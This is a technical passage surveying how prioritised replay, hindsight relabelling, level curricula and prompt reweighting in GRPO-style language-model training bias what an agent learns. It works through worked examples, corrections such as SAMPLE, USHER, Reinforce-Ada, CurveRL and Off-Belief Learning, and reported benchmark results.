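Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1, or a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average. Let Q be the value the agent learns for the gamble. A win then has an error of 5 − Q, and a loss has an error of size Q.

With α = 1, a squared loss and no weights, the error counts twice: it determines how often the agent replays a result and also how far each replay moves Q. The learned value settles where

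0.1(5 − Q)² = 0.9Q²

which is at Q = 1.25. At that point, wins make up 25% of the gambles that the agent replays, though only 10% of those it played. It therefore prefers the gamble and loses half a point on average each time.

Full weights bring Q back to 0.5. Wins then make up half of the replayed gambles, but each win has a weight of 0.2 and each loss 1.8. With partial correction, the exponent in the equation is 1 + α(1 − β) instead of 2.

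| α | β | Learned value of the gamble | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.25 | Gamble |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.01 | Gamble |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.83 | Sure reward |
| Any | 1 | 0.50 | Sure reward |

Schaul and colleagues' starting values are enough to give the right decision here, but they would not be if the prize were rarer and larger.

### Uneven sampling as a change of loss

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, show that this kind of bias amounts to using a different loss function. Each transition contributes its probability times the slope of its loss to the expected gradient, so doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the slope. A loss L₂ with priorities p therefore has the same expected gradient as a loss L₁ with uniform replay if, for every transition,

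slope of L₁ = (p / average p) × slope of L₂.

When the original loss is proportional to |δ|^τ, prioritised replay acts like uniform replay with a loss proportional to

|δ|^(τ + α − αβ).

A squared loss has τ = 2, so with α = 1 and β = 0, training on the gamble in effect minimises a cubic loss. The mean minimises a squared loss, but higher powers move the minimiser towards the midpoint between the best and worst outcomes, which is 2.5 for the gamble. If the rare outcome is a disaster instead of a prize, the same bias makes the agent too cautious.

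Under the formula, an absolute loss (τ = 1) with α = 1 also avoids the bias, without weights, because the total power is 2 and the gamble's learned value is 0.5. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, among all combinations of loss and priority with the same expected gradient, the one with an absolute loss has the least noise.

Many agents use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that. It undervalues rare prizes, while prioritising raises the estimate. In the gamble, the estimated value is 0.11 under uniform replay and 0.69 with α = 1 and no weights. The Atari agents of Schaul and colleagues also clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, which removes most of the outliers that cause the bias. Their good results therefore don't show that the bias is harmless elsewhere.

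Fujimoto and colleagues tested two corrected methods. LAP keeps prioritised replay but uses the Huber loss and gives every transition a priority of at least 1. PAL uses uniform replay with a loss that has the same expected gradient as LAP. On a simulated humanoid robot, the baseline averaged 6,438 over ten runs, ordinary prioritised replay 5,629, LAP 7,856 and PAL 8,266. The difference between LAP and PAL was within the noise on all five robot tasks, so the gains there came from the loss, not from replaying some transitions more often. Prioritising did help on Atari, where LAP beat ordinary prioritised replay in nine of ten games and PAL did worse than ordinary prioritised replay in six.

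### Replay corrections in recent agents

*Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, September 2026) tests almost the same gamble, giving agents a choice between a sure 2 and a 1% chance of 100. With α = 0.6, the equation above predicts a learned value of 3.3 for the gamble at β = 0.4, and the value falls below 2 only when β passes 0.7. The agents took the safe action an average of 61% of the time over training as β rose from 0.4 towards 1, compared with 98% under uniform replay. All of them chose correctly by the end.

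Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof point out that prioritising changes both how often the agent revisits each state-action pair, which may be useful, and how often each outcome of that pair appears, which causes the bias. Their method, SAMPLE, uses the priorities to pick a state-action pair, then draws uniformly from the stored transitions that share it. This resembles naive grounding, since the algorithm controls what the agent can see and leaves the rest to chance.

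With β fixed at 0.4, SAMPLE earned 0.95 more per choice than prioritised replay, nearly the whole difference between the two actions. The advantage disappeared when β was fixed at 1. Ordinary weights therefore work in this problem if they are at full strength throughout. On a slippery grid with large penalties for falling into holes, the estimated advantage was again large at β = 0.4 and small at β = 1, but it varied so much between runs that even the larger figure might be due to chance.

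They also added rare penalties of 30 to the training rewards of five small video games, and raised the other positive rewards to keep the mean unchanged. In four of the games, prioritised replay with a rising β did far worse than SAMPLE. In Space Invaders, for example, its average return over training was 20, compared with 76 for SAMPLE. But uniform replay scored 74 there, and SAMPLE did not clearly beat it by more than one point in any of the five games, so the correction mostly undid the harm that prioritising had caused.

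To avoid large steps, implementations often divide the weights by the largest one in the batch, but this weakens the usual correction. In a batch of one, the weight is then always 1, whatever β is. For the gamble that pays 5, with α = 1 and β = 1, the learned value would be 1.25 with batches of one gamble, 0.94 with batches of two and almost exactly 0.50 with the common batch size of 32.

Another option is to change the priorities. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) ranks transitions by an estimate of how much the agent can learn from them, so that errors due to chance affect the ranking less.

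Old data creates a further problem for language-model agents. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, replay whole episodes, with priorities based on signals such as the size of the reward. Standard prioritised replay consistently made their agents worse, because it kept replaying old, high-priority episodes after the model had changed. Weights with β = 1 can only restore a uniform average over the buffer, and the buffer itself was out of date. Ma and colleagues multiply each priority by a factor that shrinks exponentially with age. With this change, replay beat training on fresh episodes alone, by 46% on a question-answering task with web-style search and 367% on the puzzle game Sokoban.

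### Relabelling failures as successes

A robot that sets out for a shelf and ends up at the door has failed, but its movements show one way to reach the door. Hindsight experience replay (HER) uses such failures for training by replacing the original goal with a place the robot reached later in the same episode. For each update that keeps the original goal, HER makes k updates with a substitute, where k is usually 4 or 8. The robot then has some successes to learn from, even if it never reaches the goals it was given.

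*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) explains that this creates a survivorship bias when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a shortcut to a goal works 25% of the time, and otherwise the robot gets stuck. The shortcut is worth 1 when it works, and a longer, safe route is always worth 0.6. Let k be 8, and let the substitute goal always be the place where the robot ended up.

Of the 900 updates from attempts at the shortcut, 100 keep the original goal, with 25 successes and 75 failures. The other 800 use a substitute goal. For 200 of these, the attempt succeeded, so the substitute is the same as the original goal. The remaining 600 count as successful trips to the place where the robot got stuck. The updates about the original goal therefore contain 225 successes and 75 failures, so the shortcut appears to work 75% of the time and the robot takes it.

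In a continuous space, a substitute goal almost never exactly matches the original. Schramm and colleagues prove that the exact solution for the original goal is then unbiased, but a neural network generalises between nearby goals, so the overestimate can still spread to the original.

Their correction starts from Bayes' rule. Let F be the probability density of the robot later reaching goal g, given its current state and action, and let F′ be the same density once the next state is known. Among updates with a substitute goal g, each next state appears F′/F times as often as it should. USHER learns these densities with a second output of the value network. It must also include failures, which HER never shows for substituted goals, so it draws a share u of the goals uniformly. The weight is then

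W = F / (uF + (1 − u)F′).

For the shortcut, F is 0.25, and F′ is 1 if the robot gets through and 0 if it gets stuck. With u = 0.1, the robot gets through in 92.5% of the relevant updates. Each of these has a weight of 0.27 and each failure has a weight of 10, so the weighted success rate is the correct 25%.

Schramm and colleagues clipped these weights to reduce noise and found that limits of about 0.77 and 1.3 worked best. In the shortcut example, limits this tight would leave the apparent success rate at 88%, so they suit only tasks where chance matters less.

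USHER succeeded more often than HER in several tasks where chance mattered:

| Task | HER | USHER |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing a ball in possible wind | 55% | 75% |
| Simulated navigation with an unreliable shortcut | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
| The same navigation on a physical robot | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The physical test is too small to show much by itself. In a driving task, HER learned to run a red light, while USHER waited. The two methods did equally well on three deterministic robot-arm tasks, where HER is unbiased. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER.

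USHER's derivation also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant in the current state. The throwing task breaks this assumption because the simulator draws the wind once and keeps it fixed for the episode. USHER still did better than HER on this task, but it underestimated its returns.

These results show that observing the goal is not enough to make a goal-selection method unbiased. This limits what follows from the claim by Jiang and colleagues that curriculum-induced covariate shift does not occur in goal-conditioned learning, because the agent observes its goal. The claim holds when a curriculum picks the goal before the episode, apart from the limits of the network's capacity. Such a curriculum can send the robot towards the shortcut ten times as often, and the shortcut will still fail 75% of the time. HER picks the goal after the episode, so the goal contains information about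 what happened. During training, a goal beyond the shortcut therefore means that the shortcut probably worked. This is not true in deployment, even though the robot sees the goal in both cases. HER is not a counterexample to the claim as Jiang and colleagues define the shift, because it does not change the distribution of environments.

### Levels with a fixed random seed

Level replay can select for luck in the same way. A simulator's random seed is a number that determines all its random draws. If a level buffer stores the seed, each replay may reproduce the same track and the same gust of wind at the same moment. The seed is then part of θ, and it is a hidden parameter because the agent usually can't infer the coming draws from its history. A curriculum that favours some seeds biases the distribution of this parameter.

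In the earlier choice between a sure 1 and a 10% chance of 5, suppose the seed determines whether the gamble succeeds. An agent that always takes the sure reward is playing optimally, but its regret is 4 on lucky seeds, where the best policy is to gamble, and zero on unlucky ones. PLR⊥ will therefore favour lucky seeds. Once these make up more than 20% of the training episodes, gambling has the higher average return in training, and the agent switches to it. Its regret is then 1 on unlucky seeds and zero on lucky ones, so the curriculum shifts back, as it did in the fruit game.

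At the equilibrium of this game, the agent gambles 80% of the time and earns 0.6 per play in deployment, where it could earn 1. If the simulator instead redrew the outcome on every visit, there would be only one level, and taking the sure reward would have no regret.

The remedy is naive grounding, in which the stored seed fixes only the visible part of the level, such as the shape of the track. A single score may still be high by luck, so averaging scores over several draws also helps.

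## Reweighted prompt distributions in language-model training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and writes several answers. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing the final number with an answer key, and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the correct answers more likely. Each prompt corresponds to a level, and the curriculum determines which prompts the model practises on.

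The model reads the whole prompt before it answers, so there are normally no hidden parameters. Training mostly on geometry doesn't change the right answer to an algebra problem. Ambiguous prompts are an exception, because the intended answer is hidden. Suppose "What is the capital of Georgia?" appears twice in the training set, once with the answer Tbilisi and once with Atlanta. A curriculum that favours prompts the model gets wrong would swing between the two versions, as PLR⊥ did in the fruit game.

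Otherwise, the curriculum biases the model through the network weights that all prompts share. Suppose a habit of reasoning at length raises success on hard problems from 10% to 20%, but lowers it on easy ones from 80% to 65% because the model sometimes abandons a correct answer. The ideal model would use the habit only on hard problems. If limited capacity forces the model to use the habit everywhere or nowhere, and half of the real prompts are hard, the habit lowers average success from 45% to 42.5%. But if a curriculum makes 90% of the training prompts hard, the habit raises average success in training from 17% to 24.5%, so the model learns it.

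### The weight inside GRPO

Many current methods are variants of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of M answers, and answer i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all 8 are correct or all 8 are incorrect, every advantage is zero.

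Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what this procedure maximises. Let p(x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x correctly, and ∇p(x) the direction in which the network's weights should move to raise it. Without the division by the standard deviation, the expected update for one prompt is ∇p, apart from a factor of (M − 1)/M that is the same for every prompt. In a large group, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it gives

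∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

The expected update over all prompts is therefore

Σ P(x) w(x) ∇p(x)

where P(x) is the probability that the curriculum selects the prompt and w(x) is the weight that the algorithm gives it, here 1/√(p(1 − p)). As with replayed transitions, selecting a prompt twice as often has the same expected effect as doubling its weight. (This leaves out the clipping that limits how far each update can move the policy.)

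In the large-group limit, GRPO weights the gradient of each prompt's success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is the slope of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts instead of the average of p. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 3.3 at 10% or 90%, and 10 at 1% or 99%.

Small groups reduce these differences. For groups of eight, Davis and Recht's exact formula gives weights of 1.9, 2.3 and 2.6. At a success rate of 1%, most groups contain no correct answer. When a group contains one, its standard deviation is 0.33 rather than the true 0.10, so GRPO divides by too large a number.

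Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this objective, or any other increasing function of p, to p itself. With a single prompt, they all have the same maximum. A model flexible enough to answer every prompt perfectly would maximise all of them. The choice can affect how quickly the model learns, but it affects the final result only when prompts compete, as in the example of long working.

### Why curricula prefer prompts solved half the time

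Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, list the size of the advantages among the signals that earlier curricula used to pick prompts. In a large group, a share p of the answers has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and the rest have −√(p/(1 − p)). The mean absolute advantage is

p √((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p) √(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

which is 1 at p = 50%, 0.6 at 10% or 90%, and 0.2 at 1% or 99%. A curriculum that maximises it will choose prompts where correct and incorrect answers are equally common.

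This preference can cancel GRPO's own weight. If the curriculum selects prompts with probability proportional to 2√(p(1 − p)), and GRPO then divides by √(p(1 − p)), every prompt ends up with the same overall weight. In the large-group limit, the expected update then optimises plain average success. The weights don't cancel if the curriculum always takes the highest-scoring prompts, because the remaining prompts get no weight.

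### Filtering after the answers are in

DAPO, a well-known variant of GRPO, discards every group whose rewards are identical and samples new prompts until the batch is full. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, object that this biases training towards problems of middling difficulty. The surviving batch does contain fewer hard and easy prompts. With eight answers, a prompt with a 10% success rate produces identical rewards 43% of the time, and a prompt with a 50% success rate does so 0.8% of the time. (Xiong and colleagues give 19% for the first figure, which is the value for 16 answers.)

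However, the discarded groups had advantages of zero, so they would not have contributed to the policy gradient. If 40% of groups remain and the algorithm averages over them, the update becomes 2.5 times as large, but each prompt's share of it stays the same. Sampling new prompts to fill the batch gives the same result in expectation. Compared with ordinary GRPO, filtering therefore does not shift the policy gradient towards prompts of medium difficulty. Hard prompts already had less influence under ordinary GRPO because the groups were small.

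The rescaling varies during training with the share of surviving groups. Optimisers such as Adam cancel most of it, because they divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size. The remaining effect is a less noisy update, since more of the batch carries information.

Filtering does change any part of the loss that doesn't depend on the advantage. Many implementations include a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, and dropping a prompt that the model always solves also drops that prompt's penalty. The argument also holds only if the baseline is each group's own mean. With raw rewards, a group of eight correct answers would contribute to the gradient, so discarding it would change the objective.

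*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates these methods by how each uses the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO omits the division, and DAPO removes groups where it is zero.

The measured effect of filtering is small and not always positive. Xiong and colleagues report an average benchmark accuracy of 45.3% for GRPO with four answers and 45.9% for DAPO on a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Cost-Aware Learning*, Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026) trained another model of the same size and family on different data and measured an accuracy of 71.2% without filtering and 70.6% with it.

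### Choosing or screening prompts beforehand

Selecting prompts by their predicted difficulty, before the model writes the answers, changes their relative weights. Data preparation often includes such a step. For example, Xiong and colleagues had the untrained model answer each problem 16 times and kept the problem only if between one and six answers were correct. A problem with a true success rate of 25% passes this test 91% of the time, and one with a rate of 50% passes 23% of the time. The selection defines a new training distribution, which stays fixed as the model improves.

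A cheaper approach is to screen each prompt with a few answers and write more only if the first ones include both successes and failures. SPEED-RL, a method from 2025 that Xiong and colleagues cite, also picks prompts of intermediate difficulty in two stages. With four screening answers, a prompt passes with probability

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

which is 88% at p = 50%, 34% at 10% and 4% at 1%. If the algorithm then trains only on new answers, these are independent of the screening result, and the prompt's usual weight is multiplied by its chance of passing. If the screening answers also count, the reduction is milder. The table gives the resulting weights on ∇p for GRPO.

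| Success rate | No screening, 8 answers | Screen with 4, train on all 8 | Screen with 4, train on 4 new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 2.61 | 1.34 | 0.07 |
| 10% or 90% | 2.33 | 1.46 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 1.86 | 1.66 | 1.41 |

Without screening, a prompt with a 1% success rate counts 1.4 times as much as one with a 50% success rate, but with screening and new answers, it counts only about a twentieth as much. Unlike DAPO's filter, screening rejects prompts whose remaining answers might have been informative, since the fifth answer could be right even if the first four are wrong.

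### Correcting the prompt frequencies

Importance weights can undo a known selection. Suppose two types of prompt are equally common in deployment, but the curriculum draws 90% of its prompts from the first type and 10% from the second. The weights are

0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the first type and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the second.

Each type then has an effective share of 0.5. In the long-working example, with hard problems as the first type, the model goes back to avoiding the habit. The weighting also adds noise. Measured by effective sample size, 100 weighted prompts are equivalent to 36 ordinary ones.

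These weights restore the original prompt frequencies but leave GRPO's own weight in place. To maximise the plain average of p, the designer must also remove the division by the standard deviation.

Weights also cannot prevent the model from memorising reused prompts, a risk that also arises with small level buffers. If each type has 1,000 prompts and the curriculum makes 20,000 draws, the model sees each prompt of the first type 18 times on average and each prompt of the second type twice. Its success rate on the first type may then overstate its ability on new prompts, which only a test on held-out prompts can reveal. This would mislead a curriculum that uses success rates to judge difficulty.

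Mohri and colleagues use importance weights for a related purpose, to save computation. Their method, Cost-Aware GRPO, draws prompts in the usual way and lets the model write all its answers. It then chooses which answers to train on, drawing answer i with probability proportional to

|Aᵢ| / √cᵢ

where cᵢ is the combined length of the prompt and answer. The size of the advantage stands in for the size of the answer's gradient, which would be expensive to compute, and the two were almost perfectly correlated in their tests. If two answers have equally large advantages but one is nine times as costly, the method draws the cheaper one three times as often and gives it a third of the weight.

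They trained three Qwen models on the DAPO set of mathematics problems and tested them on four benchmarks: AIME and AMC competition problems, MATH500 and GSM8K.

| Model size | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, Cost-Aware GRPO | Fewer training tokens to match GRPO's best AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 71.2% | 74.0% | 28% |
| 8 billion | 78.5% | 78.8% | 51% |

The 4-billion model's average rose from 77.4% to 77.9%. The 51% saving is partly due to GRPO's slow progress near its peak. Mohri and colleagues also report a stricter comparison, in which the saving was 17%. These figures count only the tokens used for updates, not those the model generated. When they also filtered out groups with identical rewards, the method averaged 69.8%, slightly below the 70.6% from filtering alone. Mixing in 1% of uniform sampling raised the method's average to 72.5%.

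The weights preserved accuracy in this experiment, but all the main comparisons use them, so the results don't show how much bias there would have been without weighting. They also don't show how well weighting would correct a curriculum that chooses the prompts themselves.

Mohri and colleagues add that they re-centre the weights around 1 for stability, and that this only multiplies the objective by a constant. That is true if they divide every weight by the same fixed number. In the example with two types of prompt, the plain average of the two weights is 2.78. Dividing by it gives 0.2 and 1.8, which still have a ratio of 1 to 9. Other ways of re-centring would change the objective:

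- Subtracting 1.78 from each weight also makes their plain average 1, but the weights become −1.22 and 3.22. Training would then push the model away from correct answers to the first type.
- Dividing by the average weight in each batch is the self-normalised method, which is biased in small batches. With 10 prompts per batch, the second type's expected share is 38% instead of 50%. With 64 prompts it is about 48%.

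### Reweighting as the aim

So far, the original prompt distribution has been the target. But a developer may care more about a model's first successes on hard problems than about its average on a particular training set, which is often just whatever collection was available. In that case, the uneven weights are part of the goal. The objective determines whether the long-working habit is worth having when half of the prompts are hard:

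| Average maximised | Weight on ∇p | Without the habit | With the habit | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0.45 | 0.425 | Without |
| 2 arcsin √p (GRPO, large groups) | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 1.43 | 1.40 | Without |
| log p | 1/p | −1.26 | −1.02 | With |

Under log p, raising a success rate from 10% to 20% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. Training on this objective trades a loss of 15 percentage points on easy problems for a gain of 10 on hard ones.

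Xiong and colleagues choose log p as the objective for Reinforce-Ada, where p is the model's probability of answering a prompt correctly. They argue that hard prompts are the most informative, and that sampling a small, fixed number of answers per prompt wastes them. Multiplying the gradient by 1/p doesn't help if none of the answers is correct, so their methods sample more answers for hard prompts. If the model keeps sampling until it gets one right, the expected number of answers is 1/p, so the sampling itself applies the 1/p weight and p doesn't need to be estimated.

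One version estimates p from past results, samples a number of answers proportional to 1/√p, and multiplies the gradient by another 1/√p. The balanced version samples until it has enough correct and incorrect answers or reaches a limit of 32. It then uses four of them for the update, two of each kind if possible, and estimates p from all the answers sampled.

This balancing selects answers by their outcome, which introduces a further weight. Averaged over correct answers, the gradient of the log-probability is ∇p/p, and over incorrect ones it is −∇p/(1 − p). With equal numbers of each and advantages of 1 − p and −p, the expected update is

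½ [ (1 − p)/p + p/(1 − p) ] ∇p.

The weight is 1 when the success rate p is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 10% or 90%. To maximise log p, it should be 2 at 50%, 10 at 10% and 1.1 at 90%. In their text, Xiong and colleagues also multiply the update by 1/p, which raises the weight at 10% to 46, but their algorithm listing omits this factor. Neither version maximises log p exactly. Multiplying the correct answers by 2p and the incorrect ones by 2(1 − p) would remove the effect of the balancing, and a single factor of 1/p would then give the intended objective.

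They tested the balanced version on four models, with an average over MATH500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and a set of 230 competition problems:

| Model | GRPO, 4 answers | Balanced Reinforce-Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.3% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.9% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 66.5% | 67.6% |

Some of the gain comes from generating more answers. On the smallest model, each training step took 2.8 times as long as with four-answer GRPO, and GRPO with 16 answers scored 47.3%. The version that estimates p has a budget similar to that of eight-answer GRPO and scored 46.5%, compared with 46.1% for eight-answer GRPO. Xiong and colleagues rank this version above 16-answer GRPO in their discussion of efficiency, although it scored lower in their results.

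All four models also earned more reward on the training prompts with Reinforce-Ada than with GRPO. This is the paper's closest result to a test on the original prompt distribution, but the models had trained on these prompts, and the initial filter had removed the easiest and hardest ones.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, argue that no weighting is best for every purpose, because the choice depends on how much the designer values rare successes. They also object to weights that depend only on p. Early in training, most success rates are close to zero, so such weights barely distinguish between prompts. Their method compares each prompt with others that the model has seen recently:

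w(x) = f(p(x)) / F(p(x))

Here F(p) is the share of recent prompts with a success rate of p or less, and f(p) is the density of prompts at that rate. Suppose the model writes eight answers per prompt. Of the recent prompts with mixed results, 20% had one correct answer, 5% had four and 30% had seven, and half had four or fewer. The relative weights are 0.2/0.2 = 1 for one correct answer, 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for four, and 0.3/1 = 0.3 for seven. The hardest group always has the highest weight, but a large group of easy prompts can have a higher weight than a small group of moderately hard ones.

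At each step, CurveRL increases the average of log F(p), where p is the success rate on a prompt and F is the cumulative distribution of success rates, estimated from the last ten batches. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(p) would equal p and the objective would be log p. But F changes as the model improves. If F always matched the current success rates exactly, the average of log F(p) would be −1 however good the model was, so it can't be a fixed measure of progress.

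Sun and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They compared CurveRL with GRPO and with MaxRL, a method that approximates the log p objective. The table gives average success rates over five benchmarks, including AIME 2025 and MATH-500, both for a single attempt and for at least one success in 64 attempts.

| Method | 1.7B model, 1 attempt | 1.7B model, 64 attempts | 4B model, 1 attempt | 4B model, 64 attempts |
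|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.1% | 32.6% | 25.1% | 43.7% |
| MaxRL | 16.9% | 37.7% | 26.4% | 48.7% |
| CurveRL | 17.1% | 39.9% | 26.7% | 53.4% |

The gains are much larger with 64 attempts, as expected from an objective that rewards occasional success on hard problems. With one attempt on MATH-500, the easiest of the five benchmarks, CurveRL did slightly worse than MaxRL on both models. The main results all use external benchmarks, so they don't measure how average success changed on new problems from the training distribution.

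Actor-Curator, by Gu and colleagues, also trains on a biased selection of problems, but it has a different aim, which is to maximise expected reward under a fixed evaluation distribution. A second neural network, the curator, learns to choose the problems that will most improve the model by that standard. After each update, the method estimates the improvement on each selected problem and multiplies that estimate by an importance weight.

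The weight corrects only the curator's estimates. The language model trains on the selected problems with an ordinary algorithm such as GRPO. If 90% of the problems the curator selects are hard, the policy gradient is computed on that same mix, whatever the evaluation distribution is. The curator can learn to avoid selections that lead to poor updates, but nothing makes each update follow the gradient of the stated goal.

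The estimate of improvement is also limited because it counts only how much training on a problem improves the model on that same problem, leaving out any benefit to others. It also uses the same answers that the model has just trained on, so a problem can look useful because the model is memorising it.

Gu and colleagues report relative gains over the strongest baseline of 28.6% on AIME 2024 and 30.5% on ARC-1D, a set of abstract pattern puzzles. They also tested on Countdown arithmetic puzzles, Zebra logic puzzles and MATH500, and found that training reached comparable performance up to 80% faster. The two gains are in peak benchmark scores, which are only indirect evidence about reward under the target evaluation distribution.

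## Counterfactual transitions drawn from a belief

Jiang and colleagues (2022) replace outcomes instead of reweighting them. The curriculum can put any amount of ice on the roads, so the agent gets plenty of practice with skids. But each policy update replaces what happened next with a simulated step, which they call a fictitious transition. In this step, ice is as likely as it would really be after the same history.

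The car in the earlier example has an imperfect skid test and drives on roads that are icy 2% of the time in deployment and 50% in training. Driving slowly is always worth 6, ignoring the penalty for running the test.

| Result of the test | Share of real trips | Share of training trips | Driving fast, from real outcomes in training | Driving fast, from fictitious outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
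| Skid | 6.7% | 47.5% | −94 | −20 |
| No skid | 93.3% | 52.5% | −0.5 | 9.8 |

After a clean test, an ordinary learner finds that driving fast is worth −0.5 and slows down. With fictitious transitions, the algorithm ignores whether the training road was icy, redraws the road's condition with a 0.2% chance of ice, and calculates what driving fast would have earned. The learner then correctly drives fast. It also gets seven times as much practice at deciding what to do after a skid as it would on real roads.

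Naive grounding resamples the ice before the episode starts, so skids are as rare in training as in deployment. This algorithm resamples it after the history has happened. The two methods are equivalent when the hidden parameter affects only the last reward, as in the fruit game.

### Off-Belief Learning

The technique comes from cooperative games. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) wanted to train agents that could work with partners they had never met. Agents that train together tend to develop private conventions. In the card game Hanabi, for example, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints. A hint that a card is green may come to mean "play this card", which a new partner would not know.

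Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5. When the two trained together in the ordinary way, they learned to use the light as a code, but the code varied between training runs. An Alice and a Bob from different runs therefore scored 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise.

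In Off-Belief Learning (OBL), agents interpret every past move as though their partner had followed a fixed policy π₀, such as choosing at random. A random Alice would use the light equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from it and his guess earns zero on average. Removing the barrier shows Bob the animal whatever Alice's reasons were, so the agents learn to do that and earn 5, including with partners from other training runs.

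In symbols, let τⁱ be what player i has seen and done, and let τ be the full course of the game, including the hidden cards. The belief B(τ | τⁱ, π₀) is the probability of τ given τⁱ if everyone has played π₀ so far. OBL maximises the counterfactual value

V(τⁱ) = E over τ from B(τ | τⁱ, π₀) of V^π₁(τ)

where π₁ is the policy being learned and V^π₁(τ) is the expected return if everyone plays π₁ from then on. The past follows π₀ and the future follows π₁. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the choice of actions, there is only one solution, so independent training runs should arrive at the same policy.

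The simplest way to get the right beliefs is to have everyone play π₀ up to some point in the game and then switch to π₁. Like naive grounding, this would almost never reach the situations that good players get into. If π₀ picks at random among 20 possible moves each turn, it will make a particular series of ten moves about once in 10¹³ attempts. Hu and colleagues therefore let the agents play with their current policy. At each move, a belief model draws a hand of cards that fits what the player has seen. The algorithm simulates the player's move and the partner's reply from there, and learns from the resulting rewards and next value.

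Giving an ordinary learner the correct belief as an extra input isn't enough, because the learner would still train on real outcomes and develop conventions. Similarly, giving a car the correct 2% chance of ice as an input won't help if half of the roads it trains on are icy.

"Off-Belief Learning" compares OBL with Other-Play in two-player Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25. Other-Play prevents only conventions based on the game's symmetries, such as interchangeable colours. Level-1 OBL agents assume that past play was random, and each higher level uses the policy from the level below as π₀.

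| Method | Score with itself | Score with independently trained copies | Score with a bot that imitates humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| OBL, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

The level-1 agents' scores barely fell when they played with copies from other training runs, as the theory predicts. Researchers still use these agents. For example, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compares OBL levels to study how much players read into each other's moves.

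Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to curricula by treating the curriculum as a co-player that chooses the level and then does nothing for the rest of the episode. The true distribution P̄ replaces π₀. The agent learns to interpret each road as though P̄ had picked it, even though the curriculum did.

### SAMPLR step by step

Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR) adds fictitious transitions to PLR⊥. The driving experiments use two copies of the simulator. When the curriculum replays a track, SAMPLR does the following at every time step.

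1. It draws an ice rate from the true posterior given the history so far, and uses this rate to redraw the ice on all the tiles the car has not visited.
2. It sets the second simulator to the exact physical state of the first, but with the redrawn ice.
3. The agent chooses an action.
4. The second simulator carries out the action and returns a fictitious reward r′ₜ and next state s′ₜ₊₁. The first simulator also carries it out, with the original ice, and the real result becomes part of the history.
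5. The algorithm computes the temporal-difference error from the fictitious quantities:

δ′ₜ = r′ₜ + γV(s′ₜ₊₁) − V(s′ₜ)

PPO then updates the policy from these errors, and the curriculum uses the same errors to score the track. The curriculum also has to score new tracks, but the printed algorithm generates fictitious transitions only on replayed ones, so an implementation must also generate them on new tracks, without updating the policy.

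The paper is inconsistent about step 3. In the main text, the agent chooses its action from the real observation, but in the appendix it chooses from the fictitious state. This makes no difference if the belief is exact and the policy uses only observations, because every state the belief can produce then fits what the agent has seen. If the belief is approximate, the fictitious state may look different from the real one, and the action may suit only one of them. Passing the full fictitious state to the policy would also reveal the ice, which the car won't see in deployment.

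The belief itself is easy to compute in this problem. The prior for a track's ice rate is Beta(1, 15), so after N₊ icy tiles and N₋ dry ones, the posterior is

Beta(1 + N₊, 15 + N₋)

with mean (1 + N₊)/(16 + N₊ + N₋).

| Ice so far | Posterior | Mean ice rate |
|---|---|---|
| No tiles visited | Beta(1, 15) | 6% |
| 0 of 10 tiles | Beta(1, 25) | 4% |
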